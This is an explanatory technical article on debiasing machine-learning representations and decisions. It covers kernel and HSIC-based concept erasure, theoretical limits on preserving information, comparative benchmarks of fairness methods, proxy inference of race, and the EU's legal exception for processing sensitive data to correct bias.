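|---|---|---|---|
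| Linear | 54% | 98% | 97% |
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 97% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 98% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 98% | 97% |
| Equal mix of kernels | 49% | 98% | 97% |

Erasure with each kernel gave some protection against classifiers using the same kernel but none against the neural network. The WEAT stereotype test would not have revealed this failure, because its score for linking male names with science and female names with the arts fell from 1.56 to about 0.74 with every kernel.

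An example with a single feature, x, shows why protection against one type of classifier doesn't carry over to another. Suppose x is −2 for a third of women and 1 for the rest, while it is 2 for a third of men and −1 for the rest. Both groups have an average x of 0 and an average x² of 2, so a method that equalises these averages would leave the data unchanged. But 2x − x³ is positive for every woman and negative for every man, so a cubic classifier can still separate them.

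Erasure with the Gaussian kernel failed even though the kernel covers all powers of x. Akbari and colleagues explain that erasure in the expanded space stops only classifiers that are linear in that space, so a classifier that applies a further nonlinear function to the same coordinates can still predict the group. Their method, Obliviator, changes the original vectors and then measures whether the expansions of the new vectors still depend on the group.

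### Measuring dependence with HSIC

Obliviator's measure is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which captures whether people with similar vectors also tend to belong to the same group. For n people, the estimate is

HSIC = (1/n²) trace(KHLH).

K contains the similarity of every pair of vectors, and L contains the similarity of every pair of group labels, such as 1 for the same group and 0 for different groups. H subtracts averages, and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With two equally large groups, HSIC is a quarter of the difference between average similarity within groups and average similarity between groups.

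In the four-point example, the dot product averages 0 both within and between groups, so HSIC is 0 and misses the pattern. With the Gaussian kernel and γ = 1/4, the average similarity is 0.57 within groups and 0.37 between them, so HSIC is 0.05. For a whole population, HSIC with a Gaussian kernel is zero only if the vectors and the groups are independent.

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, use a closely related measure to choose a projection that makes the groups' whole distributions match. In the example, dropping x₂ is enough, because half of each group then has 1 and half has −1. They chose a projection because erasure destroys information, so the map should be irreversible. The developer decides how many directions to keep. Keeping fewer hides the attribute better but loses more of the other information.

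### How Obliviator works

Obliviator alternates between training an encoder and realigning its output. The encoder is a small neural network that turns the current vector Xⁱ into a new vector Z. Its training minimises

HSIC(Z, S) − τ_y HSIC(Z, Y) − τ_x HSIC(Z, X) − τ_i HSIC(Z, Xⁱ),

where S is the protected attribute, Y the task label and X the original vector. The weights τ set how much each kind of information matters. A developer without task labels can leave out the term with Y.

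The realignment step computes functions of Z that covary as strongly as possible with the task label and the earlier vectors, but have no covariance with the protected attribute in the kernel's space. The values of these functions become the input for the next round. Realignment strengthens useful information that the encoder has weakened, so the next encoder is less likely to discard it. When Akbari and colleagues trained a single encoder without these rounds, the accuracy of predicting gender and occupation from its output fell at first, then levelled off before gender was hidden.

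After each round, the researchers trained ten new attackers (three neural networks and seven support vector machines) and recorded the highest accuracy among them. Plotting this against task accuracy shows how much task accuracy is lost with each further reduction in leakage. They repeated the rounds until the attackers did little better than always guessing the larger group. The best earlier methods left attacker accuracy well above that level, as the table shows.

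| Data | Attacker's advantage over guessing, BERT without further training | The same, BERT fine-tuned for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies, gender | 8 points | 14 points |
| Tweets labelled by sentiment, race | 9 points | 13 points |
| Tweets labelled by mentions, race | 12 points | 12 points |

Obliviator also had higher task accuracy than the earlier methods at every level of leakage. On the biographies, it reduced the root-mean-square gap between men's and women's true-positive rates from 15.7 to 4.6 points. But the average gap between how often the classifier predicted each occupation for men and for women fell only from 2.0 to 1.5 points. That gap would be zero if the vectors used in this test were fully independent of gender, so they probably still carried some information about it.

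As with nullspace projection, erasure reduces task accuracy much more when the attribute predicts the task label. Akbari and colleagues reduced attackers' accuracy at predicting race to 55% in tweets labelled by sentiment. When each racial group had written half of the positive tweets, sentiment accuracy fell from 75.4% to 74.5%. When one group had written 80% of them, it fell from 72.4% to 57.8%. They attribute the larger drop to the skewed sample distorting the HSIC estimate, but even with a perfect estimate, erasing race would still conflict with predicting a label associated with it.

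### Reconstructing the vector with the group supplied

In October 2026, Simai and colleagues proposed a simpler method. An encoder e turns the vector x into a code z of 512 numbers, and a decoder d tries to reconstruct x from z and the person's group c. Training minimises

‖x − d(z, c)‖² + λ HSIC(z, c).

The decoder already receives the group, so the code does not need to contain it, and the HSIC term penalises the encoder for storing it there. Accurate reconstruction requires the code to keep everything else. In the four-point example, z = x₁ is a perfect solution because the decoder can output (x₁, x₁) for a woman and (x₁, −x₁) for a man.

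The method uses no task labels. Simai and colleagues argue that reconstruction preserves information better than Obliviator's HSIC terms do. For example, dividing every number in Z by 1,000 loses no information but brings the HSIC between Z and X close to zero. Obliviator rescales its vectors, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

On the biographies, the new method kept more information about occupation at similar levels of gender leakage. The ranges cover Obliviator with and without task labels.

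| Base model | Attacker's accuracy for gender | Occupation accuracy, Obliviator | Occupation accuracy, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 56–61% | 74% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 56–65% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63% | 66–74% | 81% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57% | 50–70% | 76% |

The researchers compared sentiment accuracy at similar levels of fairness on DIAL-SENTIMENT, a set of tweets labelled by sentiment and by dialect, which serves as a proxy for race. Always guessing the more common sentiment would be right 54.6% of the time.

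| Method and base model | Sentiment accuracy at a parity gap of about 3 points | Sentiment accuracy at a true-positive gap of about 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| New method, BERT | 69% | 70% |
| Obliviator without task labels, BERT | 60% | About 60% |
| Obliviator with task labels, BERT | 67% | Gap never this small |
| Obliviator without task labels, DeepSeek | 61% | About 60% |
| Obliviator with task labels, DeepSeek | Gap never this small | Gap never this small |

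Simai and colleagues trained five versions for each method and reported the one with the best balance between leakage and task accuracy. A developer who trains only once will probably get somewhat worse results.

### Why the base model matters

Akbari and colleagues found that erasure did less damage to task information with Llama and DeepSeek than with BERT and GPT-2. When erasure used task labels with DeepSeek, hiding gender only slightly lowered accuracy in predicting occupation. Their explanation is that more capable models store gender and occupation more separately, so an algorithm can remove one with less damage to the other. They conclude that the damage depends on what a particular model has learned and need not reflect a real-world link between the two.

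They inferred this separation from the results and did not measure it independently. The models also differ in other ways, including vector length. BERT and GPT-2 produce 768 numbers per text, Llama produces 2,048 and DeepSeek produces 4,096, and a longer vector may leave more room for separate information. DeepSeek also lost more accuracy than BERT under the newer method. Its occupation accuracy fell from 84.8% to about 76%, while BERT's fell from 80.5% to about 74%, so DeepSeek stayed ahead only because it started higher. All four models date from 2024 or earlier.

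No base model can remove the cost entirely, since parity requires errors whenever base rates differ.

### How much information can survive

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, calculate the most that any method could preserve. They measure information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. I(Z; X) is the information that the new vector Z carries about the original X, and H(X | S) is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows the group S. If Z reveals nothing about S, then

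I(Z; X) = I(Z; X | S) ≤ H(X | S).

The equality holds because an erasure method computes Z from X alone. The inequality holds because Z cannot remove more uncertainty than there is. In the four-point example, X contains two bits, one of which is gender, so at most one bit can survive erasure. Keeping only x₁ preserves one bit.

The proof assumes finitely many possible vectors, more vectors than groups, and no vector that occurs in two groups. A method can reach the limit only if the groups' lists of probabilities match. It can then pair each woman's vector with an equally common man's vector and replace both with the same new one.

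Suppose instead that women have two equally common vectors, while 90% of men have one vector and 10% another. Perfect erasure is still possible if the method assigns some new vectors at random. One such map gives each of two new vectors to half of each group, but it preserves only 0.55 bits on average, compared with a limit of 0.73. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues have no general formula for the best map in such cases. In practice they also have to estimate the probabilities from samples, which is difficult for vectors of 3,072 numbers like those they took from an OpenAI embedding model.

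The limit applies to all preserved information, including information that a later task can't use. Suppose half of each sex are nurses and half are engineers. A map could give female nurses and male engineers one new vector, and female engineers and male nurses another. This preserves the maximum of one bit and hides each person's sex, but the new vector helps predict occupation only if the person's sex is already known.

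Simai and colleagues' guarantee has the same weakness. They prove that a code preserves as much information as possible if it allows perfect reconstruction and is independent of the protected attribute. But the decoder also receives the group label, so it could reconstruct the data even if the code were scrambled differently for each sex. Their proof also assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the attribute, which is not true of occupation and gender. When they gradually broke this assumption in simulations, the attribute stayed hidden, but the code lost more and more of the information that overlapped with the attribute.

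### What a failed attack shows

As with adversarial training, an attacker's failure shows only that one type of classifier, trained in one way on a certain amount of data, did not find the information. In one of Akbari and colleagues' tests, neural networks failed to learn information that was present. They did no better than chance, while a support vector machine was right about 80% of the time. After the researchers reduced the number of coordinates, the networks did about as well as the support vector machine.

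Testing with several kinds of classifier can reveal leakage that one kind misses. After erasure with Simai and colleagues' method, a four-layer neural network identified race in the tweets labelled by mentions with 52.9% accuracy, against 50.1% for guessing. A nearest-neighbour classifier reached 57.3%. Using its predictions as decisions would create a gap of almost 15 percentage points in acceptance rates between racial groups.

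Simai and colleagues also tested for dependence without training an attacker. They calculated HSIC on new tweets and compared it with its values after shuffling the race labels 500 times. If the vectors were independent of race, about one sample in 20 would appear dependent by chance. With 1,000 tweets per sample, none of 20 samples appeared dependent. With 5,000 tweets per sample, 13 of 20 did for the mentions data and 10 of 20 for DIAL-SENTIMENT. The method had reduced HSIC at least 67-fold on both datasets, but some dependence on race remained, and detecting it took thousands of tweets.

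## How much the methods change decisions in tests

Researchers who invent a method usually test it themselves, on a few datasets and against rival methods they choose. Broader comparisons apply many methods to the same data, and their results are less consistent. In an early example, *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (2018), Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues found that results changed when they split the same data differently between training and testing. They concluded that the methods might be more brittle than researchers had thought.

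On small datasets, chance alone can produce such changes. The German credit dataset describes 1,000 people, so a test set of 30% contains 300. Suppose these are 100 women and 200 men, and that in the long run the classifier accepts 70% of each sex. The standard error of the measured gap is

√(0.7 × 0.3/100 + 0.7 × 0.3/200) = 5.6 percentage points.

About one in three splits would therefore show a gap of more than 5.6 points in either direction, even though the true gap is zero.

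### Seventeen methods on eight tasks

*A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared 17 methods on eight tasks from five datasets, including Adult and COMPAS. It counted different settings of the same method separately. The study combined the methods with seven learning models and repeated each combination 50 times with new data splits.

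Fairness improved significantly in 46% of cases, averaged over four measures. The gap between groups narrowed in 59% of cases for acceptance rates and 52% for true-positive rates, but in only 24% for overall error rates. Accuracy fell significantly in 66% of cases, and predictive performance fell significantly in 53%, averaged over 11 measures.

A statistically significant fall can be small in practice. Chen and colleagues divided each change by the variation between runs and called the change large if the result was at least 0.8. If accuracy typically varies by 0.5 points between runs, a fall of 0.4 points counts as large.

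To judge whether a gain in fairness justified the loss of performance, the researchers compared each method with a crude alternative that overwrites a random share of the ordinary model's decisions with the most common label. Suppose a model accepts 40% of men and 20% of women, and rejection is the most common label in the data. Changing a random half of all decisions to rejections lowers the acceptance rates to 20% and 10%, which halves the gap. A useful method should narrow the gap as much with a smaller loss of accuracy. Reweighing either beat the crude alternative in this way or improved both fairness and performance in 77% of runs, more than any other method. It made both worse in 12% of runs, compared with 25% for all methods together.

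The table shows how the five methods that only alter the data ranked among the 17, where 1 is best. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which no other method had a better trade-off between fairness and performance. Fair-SMOTE adds artificial records until every combination of group and label is equally common, then removes ambiguous records.

| Method | Mean rank, gap in acceptance rates | Mean rank, gap in error rates | Mean rank, accuracy | Best trade-off |
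|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning fair representations | 2 | 15 | 14 | 10% |
| Reweighing | 5 | 7 | 4 | 13% |
| Disparate impact remover | 8 | 8 | 3 | 27% |
| Optimized pre-processing | 9 | 8 | 10 | 20% |
| Fair-SMOTE | 10 | 8 | 9 | 6% |

Reweighing was reliable but rarely the best. Optimized pre-processing had the best trade-off in 77% of comparisons on COMPAS with sex as the protected attribute, but never on Adult or German credit. Even the best method overall, Fairway, which changes both the data and the training, came first in only 30% of comparisons.

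The representations of Zemel and colleagues did very well on the gap in acceptance rates between groups but badly on the gap in error rates, because improving one measure can worsen the other. A classifier that rejects everyone has no gap in acceptance rates, but its error rate in each group equals that group's base rate, so the error rates differ if the base rates do. Friedler and colleagues had found that many fairness measures correlate strongly. In the later study, the measures based on acceptance rates and true-positive rates did so too, but changes in the error-rate gap correlated weakly and negatively with changes in the other measures.

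### Conventional methods and prompts

Large language models can make the same kinds of decision when given a person's record as text and some labelled examples. Developers can try to reduce bias by changing the examples, for instance by balancing the groups or flipping some labels. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, compared eight such prompt-based methods with eight conventional ones on six tasks. The prompt-based methods used GPT-4o mini and 16 examples.

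On average, the conventional methods had 48.3% smaller gaps in acceptance rates, 59.6% smaller gaps in true-positive rates, and 11.1% higher accuracy. They still did better overall when Li and colleagues repeated the Adult tasks with GPT-5 and three other stronger models.

Three of the conventional methods used pre-processing. Correlation Tuning recodes the protected attribute of some people, as described earlier. LTDD uses linear regression to find the parts of features associated with the protected attribute, then removes them. FairMask uses a second model to adjust the recorded attribute before classification. The table gives the gaps in acceptance rates in percentage points. The credit task is to predict whether a customer will default.

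| Task | No mitigation | Correlation Tuning | LTDD | FairMask | Prompt-based average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 18.1 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 17.6 | 15.4 |
| Adult, race | 9.8 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 9.2 | 10.6 |
| COMPAS, sex | 28.4 | 6.0 | 7.3 | 14.2 | 13.1 |
| COMPAS, race | 28.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 | 19.2 | 38.9 |
| Credit, sex | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| Credit, age | 5.3 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 6.8 |

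None of the three methods changed accuracy by more than 0.7 points on any task. Correlation Tuning did best or tied for best among them on every task, but it left almost three quarters of the gap between men and women on Adult. Adversarial training, an in-processing method, reduced that gap to 4.8 points but widened the gap in true-positive rates from 9.6 to 21.8 points. Correlation Tuning reduced the true-positive gap to 2.8 points, and LTDD widened it slightly, to 12.0.

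Li and colleagues noticed that earlier studies reporting better results for prompt-based methods had used artificially balanced test sets, with equal proportions of each group and label. When they replaced balanced test sets from the Adult dataset with natural samples, the average gap in acceptance rates grew by 138.4% and the gap in true-positive rates by 49.7%.

Differences in base rates can explain much of the change in acceptance rates. In Adult, about 31% of men and 11% of women have a high income. The earlier classifier, with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 20% for both sexes, would therefore have an acceptance rate 14 points higher for men than for women. In a balanced test set, half of each sex have a high income, and the gap disappears without any change to the classifier.

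True-positive rates do not depend on base rates in this way. For sex, the average gap in true-positive rates was slightly smaller on the natural samples (8.0 points against 8.6), so the whole increase came from race. The increase may be partly noise, because each test sample had only 512 people and a natural sample probably contained few high earners from the smaller racial group. Since the study ignores the direction of a gap, random variation makes the average gap look larger.

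### Training on private synthetic data

Organisations that cannot share personal records sometimes release artificial ones with similar statistics. To protect individuals, the program M that generates the data can satisfy differential privacy, which requires that

P(M(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ O)

for any set of outputs O and any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record. At ε = 0.05, changing one record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 5%. This requires adding noise, which can distort the data and widen the gaps between groups.

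In *Where to Intervene*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) trained classifiers on private synthetic versions of four datasets and tested them on held-out original records. Compared with using private data alone, adding a fairness method on average narrowed the gap between groups in acceptance rates by 8.8 points and in true-positive rates by 11.9 points, but widened the gap in accuracy by 2.0 points. These averages cover methods from all three stages.

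Reweighing was the most consistent of the pre-processing methods, and it reduced gaps between groups in acceptance rates more clearly than gaps in true-positive rates. Fair representations often brought both gaps close to zero but greatly reduced accuracy. On the COMPAS dataset, the transformed data sometimes contained only one of the two labels, so no classifier could learn from it.

Angelozzi and Arcolezi found that the disparate impact remover had almost no effect, although it had done well in Chen and colleagues' comparison. They suggest that the way they prepared all the datasets did not meet the method's assumptions. The same method can therefore perform very differently depending on how a developer sets it up.

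The better of two post-processing methods beat the best pre-processing method in 72.8% of comparisons, on a score that combined fairness with predictive performance. The researchers think this is because post-processing adjusts the decisions directly instead of learning a correction from noisy data. Post-processing had the advantage of using some real records for tuning, but the pattern was the same when the researchers made those records private too.

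### Whether embedding scores predict unfair decisions

Researchers often judge a debiased word embedding by its WEAT score, assuming that a lower score means fairer applications. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) tested this assumption with word2vec and with fastText, which also learns vectors for fragments of words.

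The researchers made many versions of each embedding, some more biased than the original and some less. One technique was to remove up to 5% of the training text, either sentences that fit a stereotype or sentences that contradicted one. The other was to move the finished vectors, for example pushing "she" and "housekeeper" apart or pulling them together. The researchers then trained an application on each version and compared the embedding's WEAT score with the application's gaps between groups in precision and recall. For hate speech, precision is the share of flagged tweets that are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful tweets that the system flags.

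| Application and bias | Correlation with WEAT, word2vec | Correlation with WEAT, fastText |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun resolution, English, gender | Moderate, positive | None |
| Hate speech, English, gender | None overall | None overall |
| Hate speech, Spanish, gender | None | Moderate, negative, for precision only |
| Hate speech, Spanish, migrants | Negative for precision in some conditions | Positive for recall when the text was altered |

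English hate speech showed no correlation overall, but for recall the correlation was positive when the researchers altered the vectors and negative when they altered the text. Before any alteration, precision with fastText was 10 points higher for hate speech aimed at men than for hate speech aimed at women, while with word2vec it was 4 points lower.

Pronoun resolution probably showed the clearest link because WinoBias and WEAT both use words about careers. In other applications, the embedding test and the application test may measure different biases. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (Katô and Miyao, 2024) therefore took the words for the embedding test from the application's own test data. Correlations were then moderate to high for some measures of application bias but weak or absent for others, so mismatched word lists only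 partly explain the weaker links.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues left out methods such as hard debiasing because these barely change which words are neighbours. They expected them to lower WEAT scores without changing the application's behaviour.

For newer text embeddings too, a classifier's accuracy at recovering the attribute doesn't reliably show how much the attribute still affects decisions. After erasure with Akbari and colleagues' 2026 method, classifiers could barely predict gender from biographies, but three quarters of the average gap between men and women in predicted occupations remained.

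### Accuracy scored against biased labels

Most of these comparisons measure accuracy against the labels in the dataset. If prejudice affected the labels, a drop in measured accuracy may reflect better decisions. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women are qualified for a job, and the employer accepted all the qualified men but only 30 of the qualified women. If the employer's decisions are the labels, a model that accepts every qualified applicant will be marked wrong on the 20 qualified women the employer rejected.

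| Classifier | Men accepted | Women accepted | Accuracy against recorded labels | Accuracy against qualifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the employer | 50 | 30 | 100% | 90% |
| Accepts everyone qualified | 50 | 50 | 90% | 100% |

On a benchmark, the second classifier would score ten points lower in accuracy. It would also count as violating equalized odds, because among people with an unfavourable label it accepts 20 of the 70 women (29%) and none of the 50 men.

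Altering the test data does not solve this problem. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) reports that Sariola and colleagues (2026) resampled hiring data until both groups had the same base rate. Conventional measures then suggested parity, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%. In a typical audit study, researchers send employers applications that differ only in the applicant's group, so they know the candidates are equally qualified.

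Resampling can hide a difference of this kind. Suppose an employer accepts men who score at least 60 and women who score at least 70. Duplicating accepted women in the data until both groups have the same acceptance rate leaves both thresholds in place. A woman who scores 65 is still labelled as rejected, while a man with the same score is labelled as accepted.

### Equality by making a group worse off

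A smaller gap does not show whether anyone benefited. In this example, the model with no gap is the worst for both groups.

| Model | Accuracy, group A | Accuracy, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Improves both groups | 91% | 86% | 5 points |
| Helps B at A's expense | 87% | 84% | 3 points |
| Harms both groups | 75% | 75% | 0 points |

Philosophers call the last outcome levelling down. Something close to it happened when Li and colleagues trained GPT-4o mini on Adult data that they had altered with LTDD. Compared with training on the original data, the gap between men's and women's acceptance rates fell from 16.8 to 1.7 percentage points, largely because the model now accepted very few people of either sex. Accuracy fell from 87.1% to 78.7%, not far above the roughly 75% that a model would achieve by rejecting everyone. The average of the model's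 accuracy on high earners and its accuracy on low earners fell from 79% to 57%, and rejecting everyone would give 50%.

Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, set a stricter standard. Besides narrowing the gap, a method must not increase the average loss in any group compared with an ordinary model:

E[loss of new model | S = a] ≤ E[loss of ordinary model | S = a] for every group a.

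The second model in the table could meet this standard, but the third could not. Whether a compromise like the third is acceptable is a moral question. If the ordinary model had favoured group A unfairly, some loss for that group might be justified.

They also tuned the ordinary model carefully before comparing it with the fairness methods. Many of those methods then failed to outperform it reliably, though one that combined several ways of varying the training images narrowed gaps without reducing accuracy. Their tests covered only image and vision-language models, but comparisons on tabular data may have a similar problem. Chen and colleagues left their logistic regressions, support vector machines and random forests at default settings, so better tuning might have achieved some of the same improvements without a fairness method.

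### When the population changes

Like a fair representation reused for a new task, a corrected model can lose parity when different people apply. Suppose a lender's corrected model accepts 60% of applicants from cities and 30% of applicants from rural areas, regardless of sex. At first, half the men and half the women live in cities, so the model accepts 45% of each sex. The lender then opens new branches, after which 70% of male applicants but only 30% of female applicants live in cities:

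- men: 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 30% = 51%
- women: 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 30% = 39%.

The gap is now 12 points and the disparate-impact ratio is 0.76, below the 0.8 benchmark. The model has not changed. Its overall acceptance rate is still 45% if equal numbers of men and women apply, so a lender that tracked only that rate would not notice the gap.

Narla proposes measuring the gap repeatedly after deployment, adding up any excess over 11 points, and issuing an alert when the total exceeds 10 points. A steady gap of 12 points adds one point per measurement and triggers the alert at the eleventh measurement. A steady gap of 17 points adds six and triggers it at the second. Narla tested this on simulated changes that moved each model's gap 60% of the way back to its original value. The test shows how the alert responds to a known change, but not how often fairness deteriorates in practice.

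### A narrow pool of datasets

Chen and colleagues cite earlier work which found that 90% of fairness papers use at most three datasets. Li and colleagues used three. Chen and colleagues used five, all of which come with AIF360, a widely used software toolkit from IBM. Several comparisons that agree may therefore share the flaws of Adult's income threshold and COMPAS's arrest records.

Ding and colleagues' replacements for Adult are available in a package called Folktables. Narla used its national data, about 1.6 million records, but trained the models on a sample of 100,000. Angelozzi and Arcolezi used only the 16,337 records from Utah. Since Ding and colleagues found large differences between states, results from one state may not hold in another.

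FairGround (Simson and colleagues, 2025) collects many datasets with information about their protected attributes, so that researchers can test methods more widely and reproduce the results. Narla used it for an evaluation covering eight areas, including healthcare, education and farm lending. Two of the eight used the same law school data because a download had failed, which left seven independent sources.

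Larger collections also need checking for features that reveal the label. The medical task was to predict heavy use of healthcare, but the raw file contained the visit counts that define the label. Folktables included the ratio of family income to the poverty line, which contains the income the model is supposed to predict. Narla excluded both the visit counts and the ratio.

The evaluation tested post-processing, but one result is relevant to any bias correction. The method narrowed the gap in acceptance rates in 9 of the 14 combinations of model and dataset where the gap was initially above 20 points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 where it was initially below 5 points. Four cases are very few, and a gap near zero has little room to shrink, but the results suggest measuring the gap before trying to correct it.

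Public datasets also leave out much of what happens when an organisation uses a model. Hort and colleagues warn that results on such data may not transfer to real applications. Chen and colleagues wanted to test deployed systems too, but the organisations that run them rarely release their code or data because of privacy and legal concerns.

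## When the protected attribute is missing or its use is restricted by law

Most methods for hiding a protected attribute work only if someone has recorded it. Reweighing needs data on which applicants are women to change the weight of their records, and LEACE needs each group's average vector to make the averages equal. Organisations often lack this information. *A Survey on Fairness Without Demographics* (Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji, 2024) gives several reasons: nobody may have asked for it, people may decline to answer, or privacy law may restrict its collection.

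Methods differ in when they need the attribute.

| Method | To fit the method | To process a new person |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the column | No | No |
| Massaging, reweighing, sampling | Yes | No |
| Correlation Tuning | Yes | Yes, as an input to the classifier |
| Repair by rank, optimized pre-processing | Yes | Yes |
| Group-blind transport | Only each group's feature distribution in a wider population | No |
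| Adversarial training, LEACE, Obliviator | Yes | No |
| Debiasing word embeddings, swapping words | Lists of gendered words or names instead | No |

Checking the result requires the attribute for at least a sample of applicants, whichever method the developer chose.

When people's groups are unknown, some algorithms look for the people a model serves worst and try to improve its performance for them. According to Kenfack and colleagues, these algorithms generally aim for equal accuracy. But the people for whom the model makes the most errors may not share a race or sex, and equal accuracy does not imply equal acceptance rates.

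### Inferring race from surname and address

American lenders generally may not ask applicants about their race, except for mortgages, where reporting rules require it. A lender that wants to test its other decisions can estimate race from surnames and addresses with Bayes' rule:

P(race | surname, address) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(address | race).

Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to three of every 10,000 Black people in the country and one of every 10,000 white people. The two products are

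- Black: 0.4 × 0.0003 = 0.00012
- white: 0.6 × 0.0001 = 0.00006.

The probability that the applicant is Black is therefore 0.00012/0.00018, or 67%. The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race, which is wrong if families with the same surname tend to live near each other.

A program that assigns applicants like this one to the likelier group will misclassify a third of them. These errors can make a gap look smaller or larger than it is. Suppose two lenders each have 100 Black and 100 white applicants, and a program assigns 80 of each group correctly.

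The first lender accepts 40% of Black and 60% of white applicants, wherever they live. The group that the program labels Black contains 80 Black and 20 white people, so its acceptance rate is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 60% = 44%. The other group's rate is 56%, so the lender measures a gap of 12 percentage points when the true gap is 20.

The second lender decides by neighbourhood, and the program also infers race from neighbourhood. The lender accepts 40% of applicants in a neighbourhood with 80 Black and 20 white applicants, and 60% in one with 20 Black and 80 white applicants. The measured gap between Black and white acceptance rates is 20 percentage points, but the true gap is 12.

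A lender can count someone with an 80% chance of being Black as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of a white one, instead of assigning them to one group. This corrects the second lender's figure but makes the first lender's worse.

| | True gap | Everyone in the likelier group | Counted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lender | 20 points | 12 points | 7.2 points |
| Second lender | 12 points | 20 points | 12 points |

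It isn't possible to tell from the inferred labels alone which lender's situation applies. A sample of applicants who state their race would help, provided they resemble the other applicants.

The same errors affect corrections. If a developer uses the first lender's past decisions as training labels and reweighs them by inferred race, the gap between the inferred groups falls to zero, but the gap between the actual groups is still 13 points. Kenfack and colleagues warn that wrong estimates of people's groups can even add to the harm.

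### Erasure guided by what people write about themselves

In *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoid assigning anyone to a group. They use data from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where many users write a short profile of themselves. The task is to predict from a question and an answer whether the answer received a high score.

Their method, H-SAL, adapts an earlier linear erasure method called SAL, which removes the directions in which text vectors covary most with the attribute's labels. H-SAL replaces each label with a vector h that a language model computes from the author's profile. With x as the vector of the question and answer, it calculates

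Ω = (1/n) Σ x_i h_iᵀ

and then x̂ = (I − UUᵀ) x,

where U contains the k directions of x that covary most strongly with the profiles. Suppose four answers have the vectors (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). The first two authors mention Britain in their profiles (h = 1), and the other two mention the United States (h = −1). The average of x × h is (2, 0), so the method removes the first coordinate, although nobody gave it a list of countries. Once it has found the directions, it can process new answers without profiles.

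Shao and colleagues tested H-SAL on four Stack Exchange communities with vectors from BERT, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and removed 50 directions. No author appeared in both the training and the test data. They measured gaps in true-positive rates for five attributes: country, gender inferred from display names, clusters of similar display names, site reputation and activity level. When the gaps were averaged over the three models, H-SAL left a smaller gap than SAL in 13 of the 20 combinations of attribute and community, the same gap in two and a larger one in five. The table shows four of the combinations.

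| Attribute and community | Gap: original / SAL / H-SAL | Accuracy: original / SAL / H-SAL |
|---|---|---|
| Country, Stack Overflow | 11.5 / 3.4 / 2.0 points | 67.4% / 66.8% / 65.1% |
| Country, Mathematics | 9.7 / 7.1 / 4.2 points | 61.0% / 60.9% / 57.1% |
| Gender, Super User | 11.6 / 11.6 / 10.4 points | 58.8% / 59.1% / 58.1% |
| Activity, English | 9.6 / 3.6 / 6.5 points | 63.6% / 62.2% / 61.7% |

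Surprisingly, profiles could do better than the labels. Shao and colleagues suggest that a label such as "United States" is a coarse summary, while a profile also contains place names, employers and signs of seniority. But the comparison is uneven, because SAL removed fewer directions. H-SAL was also less accurate than SAL in all 20 combinations. On the Mathematics site, it lost about a third of the original classifier's advantage over guessing, which would be right half the time.

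Some of the narrower gaps may come from weaker predictions, since a classifier that guesses at random has no gap. Removing 50 random directions hardly changed the gaps, but it also usually reduced accuracy less than H-SAL did, so this control doesn't rule out that explanation. Profiles also describe expertise, which may help predict whether an answer is good, and H-SAL can't separate expertise from nationality.

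The method misses an attribute that affects people's answers but leaves no trace in their profiles. Shao and colleagues could tell where it worked only because they had labels, or substitutes for them, to test against. A developer without either would not know how many directions to remove or whether removing them had helped.

### What European law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* lists these categories as race and ethnicity, political views, religion and philosophical beliefs, union membership, health, sex life and sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone. Sex and age are not on the list, so a European developer can record applicants' sex under the ordinary data protection rules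 but needs an exception to record their ethnicity. Estimating ethnicity from surnames may also need an exception, because the estimate is itself information about ethnic origin.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 created an exception for correcting bias, but only for providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced it with Article 4a, which also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems and models. The regulation's preamble gives the example of a tool that scores applications for public permits. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

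Anyone who relies on the exception must strictly need the data to detect and correct bias, and must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical measures limit re-use and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
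- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it strictly needed the data.

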